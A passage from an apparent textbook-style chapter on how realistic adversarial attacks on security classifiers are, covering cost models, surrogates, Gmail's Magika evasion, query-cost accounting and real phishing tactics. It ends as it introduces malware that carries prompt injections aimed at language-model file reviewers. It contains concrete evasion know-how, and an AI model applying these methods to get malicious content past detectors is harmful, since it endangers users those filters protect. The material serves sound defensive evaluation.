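minimise f(φ(T(z))) over all T in 𝒯,

provided that T(z) passes every test of function and plausibility, and that A(T(z)) = T(z) for every preprocessing step A. The last condition is strict, since a resized screenshot is never identical to the original. In practice an evaluator can check whether the page still evades the classifier after resizing.

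Meeting the constraints can change features that the attacker meant to leave alone. Pierazzi's team call these side-effect features and write them as η:

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a phishing page has f = 2. Replacing the logo image with text in the bank's typeface lowers f by 3, to −1, so the page should pass. But the page now has to load the typeface from another site, and this extra link raises f by 1.5, to 0.5, so the detector blocks the page. The attacker usually can't calculate η in advance and has to build the page and test it, which requires feedback or a good surrogate.

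Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a problem-space attack is possible only if there is a feature-space attack that respects the limits real objects place on the features. They also prove that such a feature-space attack guarantees a problem-space attack if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change with a valid transformation. An evaluator can therefore use the feature space to rule attacks out, but only if the limits match those of real objects. Proving that no change of up to 8 brightness levels per pixel fools the logo classifier does not rule out an attack with a new logo, because a new logo changes some pixels by more than 8 levels.

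An attacker can turn changes in feature space into changes to a real, working input. In experiments on 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, Pierazzi's team took working code from harmless apps and inserted it into malicious ones. They only added code, so that the malicious functions would keep working, and they assumed the attacker had perfect knowledge of the classifier. The altered apps evaded both DREBIN, a well-known malware classifier, and a version of it hardened against evasion. Each app took a few minutes to make on average.

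### Getting past a whole system

A page or post that fools one classifier may still be blocked by the product's other defences. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* describes how Facebook stops spam with four layers of defence. When a spammer tries to post an image with a link, the automation layer checks whether a script is performing the action. The access layer checks whether the account legitimately obtained its permission to post, since most abuse comes from fake or hijacked accounts. The activity layer looks for abnormal behaviour, such as unusually fast posting. Only the application layer examines the content, with classifiers like those that research papers usually attack.

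An attacker who sends thousands of altered images in a black-box attack would therefore run into the automation layer before learning much about the content classifier. Even an attacker who sends queries slowly gets unclear answers, because a separate response component decides whether to ban the user, remove the post, show a CAPTCHA, or wait. The same post may get different responses at different times, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible.

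Apruzzese's team call such systems "invisible" because ordinary users may not know whether the system made a decision, when, why, or what changed as a result. The commercial phishing detector is also invisible to phishers. A phisher whose page appears on the blocklist doesn't know whether the logo classifier, another classifier or a human analyst was responsible, so they don't know what to change.

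Here is an illustration, again with invented numbers. If each of four independent layers lets 30% of attacks through, the share that passes all four is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081, or about 0.8%.

Real layers are not independent. At Facebook they share information, so an account flagged as suspicious in the access layer, but not suspicious enough to block, may face a stricter posting limit in the activity layer. That makes the attacker's task harder than the multiplication suggests. Dependence can also help the attacker. A spammer who hijacks a long-established account and posts slowly by hand may pass three layers for the same reasons. If the same 30% of attacks passed every layer, the system would let through 30%, not 0.8%. The separate layers' pass rates don't determine how many attacks get through the complete system, so an evaluator has to send attacks through all of it.

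### What attackers lose by using a surrogate

Attackers who can't see or query the target model can still develop attacks on a surrogate model. Many experiments make this easy by training the surrogate and the target on the same data and using the same type of model for both. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the two differ in data source, model architecture or class balance. Each of the three can match or not, which gives eight cases.

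The study used three simple tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of images through Bing and another through Google. They trained three neural network architectures on each set at four class balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, producing 72 models in total. They then ran 12,960 tests on these models, using seven attacks that compute their changes mathematically and six plain image edits, such as blurring or covering part of the image with a black square.

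Architecture made the clearest difference. The computed attacks worked best when surrogate and target had the same architecture, and had almost no success when they didn't. The best attack, the only one of the seven designed to transfer, approached 100% success in four of the eight cases on the men-and-women task. The plain edits were generally weak, but they beat the computed attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the architectures differed. So a phisher who doesn't know the detector's architecture may gain little from computing gradients on a single surrogate.

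Class balance also affected how well attacks worked. When one class made up only 20% of the training data, attackers could easily disguise its members as the other class, but the reverse was very hard. This is a problem for a phishing detector trained on far more legitimate pages than phishing pages. The source of the data had a less consistent effect. The direction of attack between Bing-trained and Google-trained models made almost no difference for cats and dogs, but it made some difference for men and women.

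Alecci and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are far from real conditions. Their attacker also used one surrogate at a time. This may partly explain why their results look worse for attackers than those in the survey by Fenaux and Kerschbaum, who found that knowing the training data or process could largely make up for missing knowledge of the model.

### A small attack on Gmail's malware filter

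*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studies a deployed system in which the attacker needed neither a surrogate nor large changes. Gmail first compares attachments with known malware. File-type classifiers then send each file to a specialised scanner, because running every scanner on every file would be too slow. One of these classifiers is Magika, a neural network that reads only 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file. If Magika mistakes a PDF for another type, the file may never reach the PDF scanner.

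Google had published Magika with the same parameters that Gmail was using, so anyone could gain full knowledge of the model. Attackers are very unlikely to have that knowledge in intrusion detection.

The researchers tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika recognised. When they ignored whether a file would still open, changing five bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases. They then required the file to stay valid and changed only bytes that don't affect how it works, such as comments in a PDF. Across seven common formats, changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and every attack succeeded when there was no limit on the number of bytes.

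To test the whole filter, Nasr and colleagues took a malicious PDF that popular antivirus programs did not detect, altered it to fool Magika and older file-type tools, and emailed it to an account they controlled. Gmail delivered it. They had to remove the ".pdf" extension from the file's name because Gmail otherwise appeared to send the file straight to the PDF scanner. The renamed file still opened in Ubuntu's PDF viewer, but victims on other systems might have to restore the extension. One delivered file shows that the attack was feasible, but not how often it would get past the whole filter.

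The team also measured how much protection Google would gain by keeping the model's parameters secret. They trained a second model with the same design but different random starting values, then tested attacks prepared on one against the other. With ten changed bytes, 35% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 90% when the attacker had the target's parameters. Attackers who trained more of these substitute models, called surrogates, and looked for changes that fooled all of them succeeded almost as often as attackers with full knowledge of the target. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model reads also helped at first, but attackers with up to 4,096 surrogates again succeeded more than 90% of the time.

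The defence that Google finally deployed uses one round of AES encryption with a secret key to scramble the bytes before the model reads them. More rounds would have made the model much less accurate. Against this defence, an attacker who had trained 512 surrogate models had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20% of the time.

The number of bytes changed is a measure of the model's fragility, but a poor measure of how hard the attack is. Hiding 50 bytes in a comment takes little more effort than hiding 13, and Nasr and colleagues concede that a determined attacker could change more. Even random bytes can fool the defended model if there are enough of them. The defence mainly removes the advantage attackers got from the published copy, and an attacker who could query the live system might still do better.

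### When the model changes every day

Attacks take time to prepare, and an operator who retrains a model regularly can make the attacker's knowledge out of date. In *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical*, elShehaby and Matrawy tested this on three intrusion detectors: a fully connected neural network, a convolutional network and a linear support vector machine. They used a public dataset of network traffic from 2018, divided by day, and retrained each detector daily on a random sample of all the traffic so far. The retraining data contained no adversarial examples.

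The attacker had full knowledge of the model on the first day and could change its features directly. The researchers used the gradients from that day to attack the model on the same day, after one day of retraining and after two. These are the detectors' accuracies under PGD, the step-by-step gradient attack:

| Detector | No attack | Same day | One day later | Two days later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
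| Fully connected network | 99.7% | 75.0% | 94.6% | 92.9% |
| Convolutional network | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Support vector machine | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

Two other gradient attacks had similar results. Even one day's delay removed most of the damage, but accuracy overstates the recovery. The fully connected network detected 50.1% of the malicious traffic on the day of the attack, 89.6% a day later and 86.1% after two days, when about one malicious connection in seven still got through.

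The experiment gave the attacker unrealistic access to the features, but the attacker didn't update the attack after the retraining or prepare it on several surrogates. Preparing an attack on several surrogates worked well against Magika, even when the target had different parameters. The test also covered only three days of one dataset. Retraining therefore hinders attackers who depend on precise and recent knowledge of a model, but it is unclear how long it would delay one who kept adapting.

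elShehaby and Matrawy expect it to make little difference to blind changes, which don't use gradients at all. A phisher who crops logos is in the same position. Retraining the phishing detector every day would probably not stop the cropped pages until some of them, correctly labelled as phishing, were in the training data.

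## When is an attack worth the attacker's effort?

A phisher who could either crop a logo or train a surrogate model will compare what each would earn. The expected value of one attempt is

value = (p × G) − C − (q × L),

where p is the chance of success, G the gain from a success, C the cost of the attempt, q the chance of getting caught and L the loss that would follow. A viable attack has a positive value that no alternative beats, including routes that ignore the classifier, such as moving a blocked page to a new address.

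For a phisher, p is the chance that the page gets past the whole system and stays up long enough to collect passwords. G is what the phisher earns from those passwords, and L might be a closed hosting account or an arrest. An edit can change several of these at once. For example, removing the logo may raise p but lower G, because some visitors will distrust a page without one.

*When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar formula in a model of the game between attacker and defender. The model penalizes the attacker for every failed attack, whether or not anyone gets caught, because the defender may learn something about the attacker's method from the failure. The attacker can also choose not to attack.

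An attacker needs time and money both to prepare an attack and to carry out each attempt. Preparation includes learning about the target, collecting data for a surrogate, training it, buying hardware and hiring skilled people. The attacker must do some of this before knowing whether the attack is worth launching. Each attempt then takes further resources, such as computing time for each altered input and any fee per query. The attacker may also have to replace accounts that the defender closes.

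Apruzzese and colleagues found that 57% of the 88 papers they reviewed tried to measure the resources an attack or defence requires, but that these papers often left out human time and expertise. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who argued that computing an adversarial example is less expensive than engineering a tool that produces many different attacks with no telltale mark in common. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale, forcing the attacker to rewrite the tool.

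### Two attacks on the phishing detector

Suppose a phishing page that gets past the detector earns the phisher $2,000 (an invented figure). The phisher can make simple edits, such as cropping the logo, or write software that tries many variants of the page and uses the detector's responses to find one that passes.

| | Simple edits | Query-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 35% | 60% |
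| Expected gain | $700 | $1,200 |
| Labour | $50 | $600 |
| Computing and accounts | $0 | $310 |
| Expected loss from getting caught | 10% × $200 = $20 | 20% × $200 = $40 |
| Total cost | $70 | $950 |
| Value | $630 | $250 |

The search succeeds more often and would make a profit, but it isn't viable because the edits earn more.

Now suppose the defender trains the detector on edited pages, and the edits' chance of success falls to 5%. The edits are then worth $100 − $70 = $30. If the training doesn't affect the search, the search is still worth $250 and becomes the phisher's best choice. The phisher's profit therefore falls from $630 to $250, or by 60%. An evaluator who retested only the edits would conclude that it had fallen by 95%. The evaluator therefore has to recalculate the value of every attack after each change to the defence, including attacks that were not viable before.

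The phisher switches to the search only when the edits' chance of success drops below 16%, because at 16% both attacks are worth $250. If a weaker defence reduced that chance from 35% to 20%, the phisher would keep cropping logos and earn $330 a page.

An evaluator will rarely know such figures exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. Before the defence, the search would have beaten the edits only if it cost less than $570, so the evaluator just needs to judge whether the cost is above or below that amount.

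The number of pages matters too. Suppose the $600 of labour pays for software that the phisher can reuse. Over ten pages, that labour costs $60 a page, and the search is worth $790 a page even before the new defence, compared with $630 for the edits. With only three pages, the search is still worth more than the edits. Samsinger and colleagues assume that initial costs are the same for every attack. This is reasonable for comparing similar algorithms, but it would leave out the difference in initial cost between writing software and cropping a logo.

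Some attackers can only make money on a large scale. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a single spam post earns very little, since most people don't buy fake designer sunglasses, so professional spammers have to post a lot and usually automate it. A spammer could instead carefully imitate an ordinary user, which is harder to detect, but the few posts would earn too little to justify the effort. Apruzzese's team therefore expect such attacks to be rare, and accept that Facebook's checks for abnormal behaviour will miss them.

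### A rougher method

When there are no figures to put into the formula, an evaluator can use the grid that Apruzzese and colleagues propose for judging how likely an attack is:

| | Low cost to the attacker | High cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| **High benefit to the attacker** | Very likely | Likely |
| **Low benefit to the attacker** | Likely | Unlikely |

With $2,000 at stake, the edits would count as very likely and the search as likely. The grid is useful for a first sorting, but it rates each attack separately, so it would not show that the phisher has no reason to write the search software until a defence stops cropping from working.

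### The cheapest way past a classifier

In the example, the cost of the edits was given. An evaluator can estimate it by calculating the minimal evasion cost, which is the lowest cost of changes that evade the classifier.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022) recount in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* that early papers looked for the lowest-cost evasion, but that researchers largely switched to measuring changes with norms after adversarial examples were discovered in computer vision. *Evading classifiers in discrete domains with provable optimality guarantees* (2018) returned to costs. It treats an attack as a search through possible versions of an input and lets the evaluator assign any cost to each change.

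Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, applied this approach to a public dataset of 11,055 websites, of which 4,898 were phishing sites. The dataset describes each site by 30 features, such as the age of its domain. Each feature has the value −1 for suspicious, 0 for neutral or +1 for legitimate. The researchers assigned these costs to changing a feature:

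| Type of feature | Examples | One step (−1 to 0, or 0 to +1) | Two steps (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Links, login form, security certificate | 1 | 2 |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration | 3 | 6 |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, visitor traffic | 4 | 8 |

A change that a phisher can make within a day counts as one unit, and a change that takes several weeks counts as four. Allagan and colleagues justify this scale with measurements by Oest and colleagues, who found that the median phishing campaign lasted less than 21 hours and 95% ended within 72 hours. Because campaigns are so short, few phishers can wait for a domain to age.

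The attacker in this study can only make features look more legitimate, and the total cost C(x → x′) is the sum of the costs of the changes that turn x into x′. For a phishing site x that the classifier f detects, the minimal evasion cost is

MEC(x) = min C(x → x′) over all x′ for which f(x′) = "legitimate".

To find it, the researchers used uniform-cost search, a standard method for finding the shortest path through a network:

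1. Put the unaltered site on a list, at cost 0.
2. Take the cheapest version off the list and give it to the classifier.
3. If the classifier accepts it as legitimate, stop. The cost of this version is the minimal evasion cost.
4. Otherwise, add every version that is one more change away, with its total cost, and go back to step 2.

The search tried versions of each site in order of cost, so the first one to pass the classifier had the lowest cost. It stopped if no version costing 18 units or less passed. Suppose no version costing 1 unit passes. The search then tries every version costing 2 units, in which the attacker has moved either one surface feature from suspicious to legitimate or two surface features by one step each. If any of these passes, the minimal evasion cost is 2.

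The survival curve S(B) is the share of correctly detected phishing sites whose minimal evasion cost is greater than the attacker's budget B. If four sites have minimal evasion costs of 1, 2, 2 and 5, then S(1) is 75%, S(2) is 25% and S(5) is zero.

Allagan and colleagues trained four types of model: logistic regression, random forests, gradient-boosted trees and XGBoost, another form of boosted trees. Accuracy on unaltered test sites ranged from 92.7% for logistic regression to 96.5% for XGBoost. They calculated the minimal evasion cost for 300 phishing sites that all four models had detected. The median was 2 for every model, so the more accurate models were no harder to evade by this measure. They report points on the survival curve for three of the models. With a budget of 2, between 22% and 28% of sites failed to evade the classifier, and with a budget of 4, 2% or 3% failed.

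In the evasions that took the least effort, the three most frequently changed features accounted for 82% to 96% of all changes, depending on the model. For the gradient-boosted trees, these features were where the page's links lead, the state of its security certificate and where its form sends the data. Phishers can change all three quickly, and can get a certificate for free.

### A floor under the cost

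Allagan and colleagues also prove a result about the cheapest changes. Let c_min be the cost of the cheapest possible change to a single feature. Let α be the share of detected phishing sites that can get past a given classifier with one change at that price. Then

Pr(MEC ≤ c_min) ≥ α,

and if α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is at most c_min.

Each site counted in α has an evasion that costs c_min, so its minimal evasion cost, the lowest cost of any evasion, is at most c_min. These sites make up a share α of all detected phishing sites, which gives the inequality. If they make up at least half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c_min.

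Allagan and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot raise this floor by choosing a different type of model and must instead remove the easily changed features or make them harder to change. Their experiments support this advice for the four models, but the proof doesn't establish it for all classifiers, because α depends on the classifier and could be much smaller for a model that relied less on those features. The proof also doesn't explain the median of 2, since the easiest change, which took 1 unit of effort, was enough for only 31% of sites, less than half. It does explain the median of 1 in a test with only seven features, all concerning how the site presents itself, where a single 1-unit change was enough for 62% of sites.

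Another test shows how one easily changed feature can keep a classifier easy to evade. The researchers kept eight features, mostly infrastructure, but included the security certificate. The median stayed at 2, and at least 97% of the lowest-effort evasions began with the certificate. They then prevented the attacker from changing any infrastructure feature all the way to "legitimate". Against the three tree-based models, 17% to 19% of sites now had no evasion within 18 units, but every site could still evade logistic regression. The defender would also lose accuracy, which was only 87% to 90% with eight features.

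The researchers assigned the costs themselves and did not measure what phishers spend. The units represent difficulty, not money, so a minimal evasion cost of 2 means little outside this scale, and an evaluator cannot subtract it from a gain of $2,000. When the researchers doubled the cost of surface changes, the median doubled to 4. The median did not change when they halved or doubled infrastructure costs, or when they randomly changed every cost by up to 20%. The finding that attacks concentrate on a few features therefore depends mainly on surface changes being easier than infrastructure changes, which is plausible.

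A real phisher might need more effort than the calculated minimum. The researchers changed numbers in a table without building the corresponding pages, so they would have missed side effects on other features. Their search also finds the best combination of changes, which an attacker with little feedback might not, although a simpler search limited to 50 queries did almost as well, raising the share of surviving sites at a budget of 2 by at most 8 percentage points. However, a phisher could also add harmless-looking content, which the study did not allow, and extra options can only lower the minimum.

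The dataset is from 2015 and has no features for visual similarity, so the results don't directly apply to a detector that examines logos. For that detector, an evaluator would have to estimate the effort of cropping a logo, replacing it with text and making other such changes, and test each version against the whole system.

### Some targets are worth more than others

The minimal evasion cost leaves out the attacker's gain, which can differ greatly between inputs. Kireev and colleagues studied this with a dataset of about 600,000 legitimate and fraudulent card payments, where the gain is the amount of the payment. They estimated that it costs a fraudster $0.10 to disguise the type of device, $0.20 to use a different email domain and about $20 to buy a different type of card on an illegal marketplace.

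They define the attacker's utility as gain minus cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if

g(x) − c(x, x′) ≥ τ,

where τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept. The attacker therefore has a different budget, g(x) − τ, for every payment. For example, a fraudster who needs a new card for $20 would lose $5 on a $15 payment but make $1,980 on a $2,000 one. Kireev and colleagues suggest allowing for the risk of detection by subtracting the expected loss from the gain, which is the q × L of the formula above.

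The attacks on TabNet, a neural network for data in tables, succeeded for nearly all payments in the test and earned an average of $125 each. That figure somewhat overstates the profit, because the attacker could query the classifier's score for any payment for free, and finding an evasion can take thousands of queries.

They also tested adversarial training when the defender wrongly assumes that attackers will spend up to the same amount on every input. This kind of training had held up well in earlier tests on images. On a dataset of about 300,000 home loan applications, however, it gave little protection against attackers who spent more on larger loans, and in one setting it increased their profit. Training that assumed a larger budget where the attacker stood to gain more protected better against these attackers, and it worked about as well as the original training against attackers with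 a fixed budget.

A phishing detector could have the same weakness. If pages imitating one large bank earn far more than the rest, phishers will spend more on getting those pages through, and an average over all brands could hide their success. The evaluator needs only a lower bound on the phisher's costs. As Kireev and colleagues explain, a system that is secure against attackers with those costs is also secure against attackers who have to pay more.

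### Why the number of queries misleads

The 2021 phishing-evasion competition shows how misleading a query count can be as a measure of the effort an attack takes. Contestants had to alter the code of phishing pages without changing how the pages looked on screen, according to *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) by CUJO AI, the security company that supplied the detectors. An evasion counted if the detector gave the page a phishing probability below 0.1. The organisers ranked contestants by the number of evasions, then by the fewest queries used.

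The four teams with perfect scores used 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The winning pair used the fewest, but they finished 30 days after the third-placed contestant, who worked alone and used 608. If everyone had worked every day until they finished, the winners would have spent 84 days of labour (two people for 42 days) and the third-placed contestant 12. The winners would then have used 288 fewer queries but 72 more days of labour, so their method would be cheaper only if a query cost more than a quarter of a day's labour.

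These are calendar days, however, and nobody recorded the hours. The winners made their first submission on day 31 and may have done little before then, so the true difference could be much smaller. The query count does not measure that difference. It also makes the fourth team look 31 times less efficient than the winners, although Apruzzese and colleagues think this team probably automated its queries and needed little human effort.

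The rules also influenced which attacks the contestants chose. The winners, two data scientists according to Kaspersky's research site Securelist, first considered training copies of the detectors, which would have taken many queries. When they saw that a rival had needed only a few hundred, they relied on their knowledge of web code instead. If the rules had penalised manual work rather than queries, the winners might well have kept to their original plan.

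CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* (2021) reports that most contestants needed an average of only 5 to 8 queries per successful evasion. This figure doesn't include the time they spent deciding what to submit. Developers of safety filters for AI models also measure attackers' effort in hours of expert work.

### Some queries cost more than others

Even among queries, the cost can vary. If someone uploads a holiday photo to a social network, nothing happens. If they upload a forbidden image and the classifier flags it, they may lose their account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

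cost = (Q_total × c₀) + (Q_flagged × c_flagged),

where Q_total is the number of all queries, c₀ the basic cost of a query, Q_flagged the number of flagged queries and c_flagged the extra cost of each one. They tested standard attacks that see only the classifier's decision and found that between 50% and 84% of the queries would have been flagged.

Many of these attacks repeatedly look for the boundary between an image that the classifier allows and one that it flags. Suppose there are 1,000 small steps between the two images. The usual method tests the midpoint, discards half the range and repeats. It needs about 10 queries, and the classifier flags around half of them. To avoid attention, an attacker can start from the allowed image and move one step at a time until the classifier flags an image. This may take up to 1,000 queries, but only one is flagged. A compromise, taking large steps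 first and then small ones, needs at most about 63 queries, with two flagged.

Debenedetti and colleagues used the cautious method to modify an attack called RayS and tried both versions on a commercial detector of sexual images. To reach the same typical amount of distortion, they needed these numbers of queries:

| | All queries | Flagged queries | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | 225 | 172 | 25 |
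| Cautious attack | 311 | 79 | 12 |

The original attack uses fewer queries in total, but the cautious one costs less once the extra cost of a flagged query roughly equals the basic cost of a query. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate that on large social networks the extra cost is 1,000 to 10,000 times the basic cost.

The researchers calculated the last column rather than measuring it, because the detector was a paid service that did not punish anyone for submitting such images. They divided the number of flagged queries by seven, since Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations. This assumes that Meta would not notice that the accounts were connected. The attack method also does nothing to evade defences such as Blacklight, which look for series of similar queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert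 a defender.

Avoiding flagged queries can also take more effort than it is worth. For attacks that measured distortion by straight-line distance, the most cautious version cut flagged queries by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 but multiplied unflagged queries by 350 to 1,400. Debenedetti and colleagues think this would be worthwhile only if a flagged query cost about 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises their approach for neglecting unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flagged ones, and proposes minimising the total cost instead.

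A phisher who tests pages against a blocklist pays more for a blocked page than for one that stays up. A page that stays up costs almost nothing beyond its hosting, but a blocked page uses up a web address, which the phisher has to replace before trying again. An evaluator should therefore record both the total number of queries and the number the system flagged, so that anyone can later calculate the cost to a particular attacker.

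### Attackers who do not want money

Spies, activists and hobbyists may attack a classifier without expecting any profit, but they still want something, have limited time and resources, and must choose between different ways of getting it. Apruzzese and colleagues note that even states have limited resources. The evaluator can use the same formula for these attackers, with inputs that reflect their goals and limits instead of dollars.

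Suppose a spy would pay $100,000 for one official's password. With the original costs and chances of success, the simple edits, which work 35% of the time, are worth $34,930 to the spy and the query-based search is worth $59,050, so the spy chooses the search. At these costs and success rates, the search is the better choice for anyone who would gain more than $3,520 from a successful attack, because the extra 25 percentage points of success are then worth more than the extra $880 it costs. An attack that ordinary phishers would ignore may therefore be viable against a few valuable targets. The spy may also have more to lose from discovery, which would count against a method that makes many suspicious queries.

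Activists may value publicity and have little money but many volunteers. An evaluator who can't put a dollar value on publicity can still ask which available method gives the activists the best chance of success within their budget.

The formula fits hobbyists least well, because they may enjoy work that other attackers would rather avoid. They might write the search software for fun, or choose a difficult attack because it is difficult. Their gain depends on the method as well as the result, so they may not choose the attack that takes the least effort. The contestants in 2021 were in a similar position. They wanted a high place in the ranking rather than passwords, and the winners did extra work to use fewer queries even though queries were free.

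## What do real attackers do?

If attackers weigh gain against effort, most phishers should prefer simple edits to computed ones. Evidence from real attacks supports this prediction so far, but it comes from the few places where anyone could observe them.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the logs of the commercial phishing detector for adversarial examples. The detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages in July 2022. The researchers focused on the 40 websites that phishers imitated most often, and started with 9,174 pages that the detector could not classify confidently and had sent to human analysts.

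Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples. They stopped at 100 candidates, after about 4,600 pages, so even among the uncertain pages, only about 2% looked like deliberate evasion. The detector was uncertain about the rest for ordinary reasons, such as a new logo or a background that keeps changing, as Netflix's does.

The researchers then worked out what might have misled the detector on each of the 100 pages:

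| Tactic | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in an altered style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several forms or images, overlaid or in a grid | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking part of the image | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined tactics. Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking make it harder for software to read the company's name in a logo, and phishers have used such tricks against text recognition for decades. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name.

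Apruzzese's team think it unlikely that anyone computed gradients to make these pages, but they caution that you can't tell for certain from an image how someone made it. A phisher might have blurred a logo on a hunch or after experimenting on a surrogate model. Some of the blurred logos may be careless copies rather than attempts to fool a classifier.

The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks. Analysts saw a page only if the detector was unsure about it, so they would never have seen a page if an attacker had computed changes that gave it a very low phishing score. The study is therefore good evidence that phishers use low-effort tactics and that these partly work, but much weaker evidence that no phisher uses anything else.

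### What incident databases count

In August 2022 Apruzzese's team also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held more than 1,600 reports about harm from AI systems. The keyword "evasion" returned two reports and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

By mid-November 2026, incident numbers in the AI Incident Database had reached 1828. This can't be compared with the 2022 figure, which counts reports, because several reports can concern the same incident. The total also doesn't separate evasion from other kinds of harm. The newest entries at the time included a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall, a faked video of a surgeon and a romance scam with cloned voices.

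The totals depend heavily on where the editors look. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes 109 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and April, partly through a deliberate search of news from the Balkans. The editors added 148 more over the next three months, including a cluster from Kosovo, and Atherton notes that some came from older reporting. The OECD's monitor, which is compiled from news articles, listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in September 2026, nearly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

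The AI Incident Database probably misses many incidents because it relies on media reports, according to the notes to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*. Evasion is especially likely to go unreported, because journalists don't hear about a phishing page that passes a filter unnoticed. If a victim does complain, the story will be about the stolen money, and the reporter will rarely know that a classifier made a mistake. A handful of hits among 1,600 reports therefore gives an evaluator almost no information about how often evasion happens.

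### Eight cases and the reasons to doubt them

Case studies offer more detail. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. The catalogue had 33 case studies in September 2025 (MITRE ATLAS, *Updates*, 2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports more than 20 new ones and wider coverage of language models and agents. The training company EC-Council gives a total of 57.

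Many of these cases are demonstrations, so ATLAS now grades each technique by the evidence for its use. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if a hostile actor has used it in a real incident. A "feasible" grade therefore doesn't show that a real attacker could use the technique. Even a "realized" grade may be based on an attack against a very different kind of system.

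Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, examined how realistic such cases are. They also use a cost model to argue that most companies don't need robust models, meaning models that attackers cannot easily fool. Starting from the ATLAS list, they dropped cases that had no other detailed account and cases in which people attacked without computational help. They then added well-known papers that presented an attack as practical. This left eight cases, which they checked against six reasons for doubt:

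| Reason for doubt | Cases |
|---|---|
| The attacker has an easier way to reach the goal | Face-recognition hat |
| The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants | Face-recognition hat, copied translation model, Proofpoint spam filter, speaker recognition |
| The defender could largely prevent it without machine learning | Chinese tax fraud, speaker recognition |
| Researchers tested it only on curated data, without a full system | Face-recognition hat, copied translation model, speaker recognition |
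| Academics attacked a realistic or live system without malice, so it is unclear who would do it in earnest | Copied translation model |
| An outsider reported the weakness and the company acted, so perhaps no criminal ever used it | Cylance malware detector, leaked face-recognition data, Proofpoint spam filter |

None of these doubts applied to the eighth case, in which Google accused Microsoft's Bing in 2011 of copying its search results. Microsoft denied it, and Raff and colleagues note that neither the attack nor the defence needed machine learning.

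The Cylance case is the most worrying for a defender. Cylance sold an antivirus product with a machine-learning detector and a list of trusted software to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the list's contents from the product. When they inserted text from the list into malicious files, the detector classified the files as harmless. Anyone could have prepared this attack, because the company sold its product to home users, and a malware author would have had an obvious reason to. Raff and colleagues conclude that a more robust model was one of the few workable remedies. Spammers were already using the same trick against email filters, and this "good word" attack, which adds innocent words to an email, was in the research literature by 2005.

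The face-recognition hat has a paper sticker on the front, printed with a pattern computed to stop a face-recognition system from identifying the wearer. The pattern worked much less well on models other than the one it was made for, and the system's operator could defeat it by cropping the image. A strange sticker on the forehead also draws attention to someone who is trying to hide. By the definitions used here, the hat may be feasible, but it is hardly viable, because the wearer could simply cover their face.

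The reasons in the table count against attacks in different ways. The Chinese tax fraud certainly happened. The fraudsters stole photographs, used deepfakes to make the faces respond like live ones, got past a government face check and collected $77 million through false invoices. Raff and colleagues list it because registration in person, or fingerprints, would have been a better defence than face recognition. That is a good reason to choose a different defence, but it doesn't make the attack any less likely against an organisation that still relies on face recognition.

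In six of the eight cases, the weakness was found or demonstrated by researchers or others who disclosed it. Only the tax fraud and the alleged copying of search results involved someone pursuing their own gain. Eight hand-picked cases are not enough to estimate a rate, and the selection excluded attacks carried out by hand, such as a phisher cropping logos in an image editor. The cases can help an evaluator judge whether a particular computed attack makes sense, but not how common such attacks are compared with manual ones.

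### Malware with a message for the AI

Since 2025, researchers have found clearer evidence of attackers who target a model on purpose. Security teams now often use a language model to read suspicious files and help judge whether they are malicious. This makes the language model a classifier, and attackers can try to mislead it by placing a prompt injection in the file.

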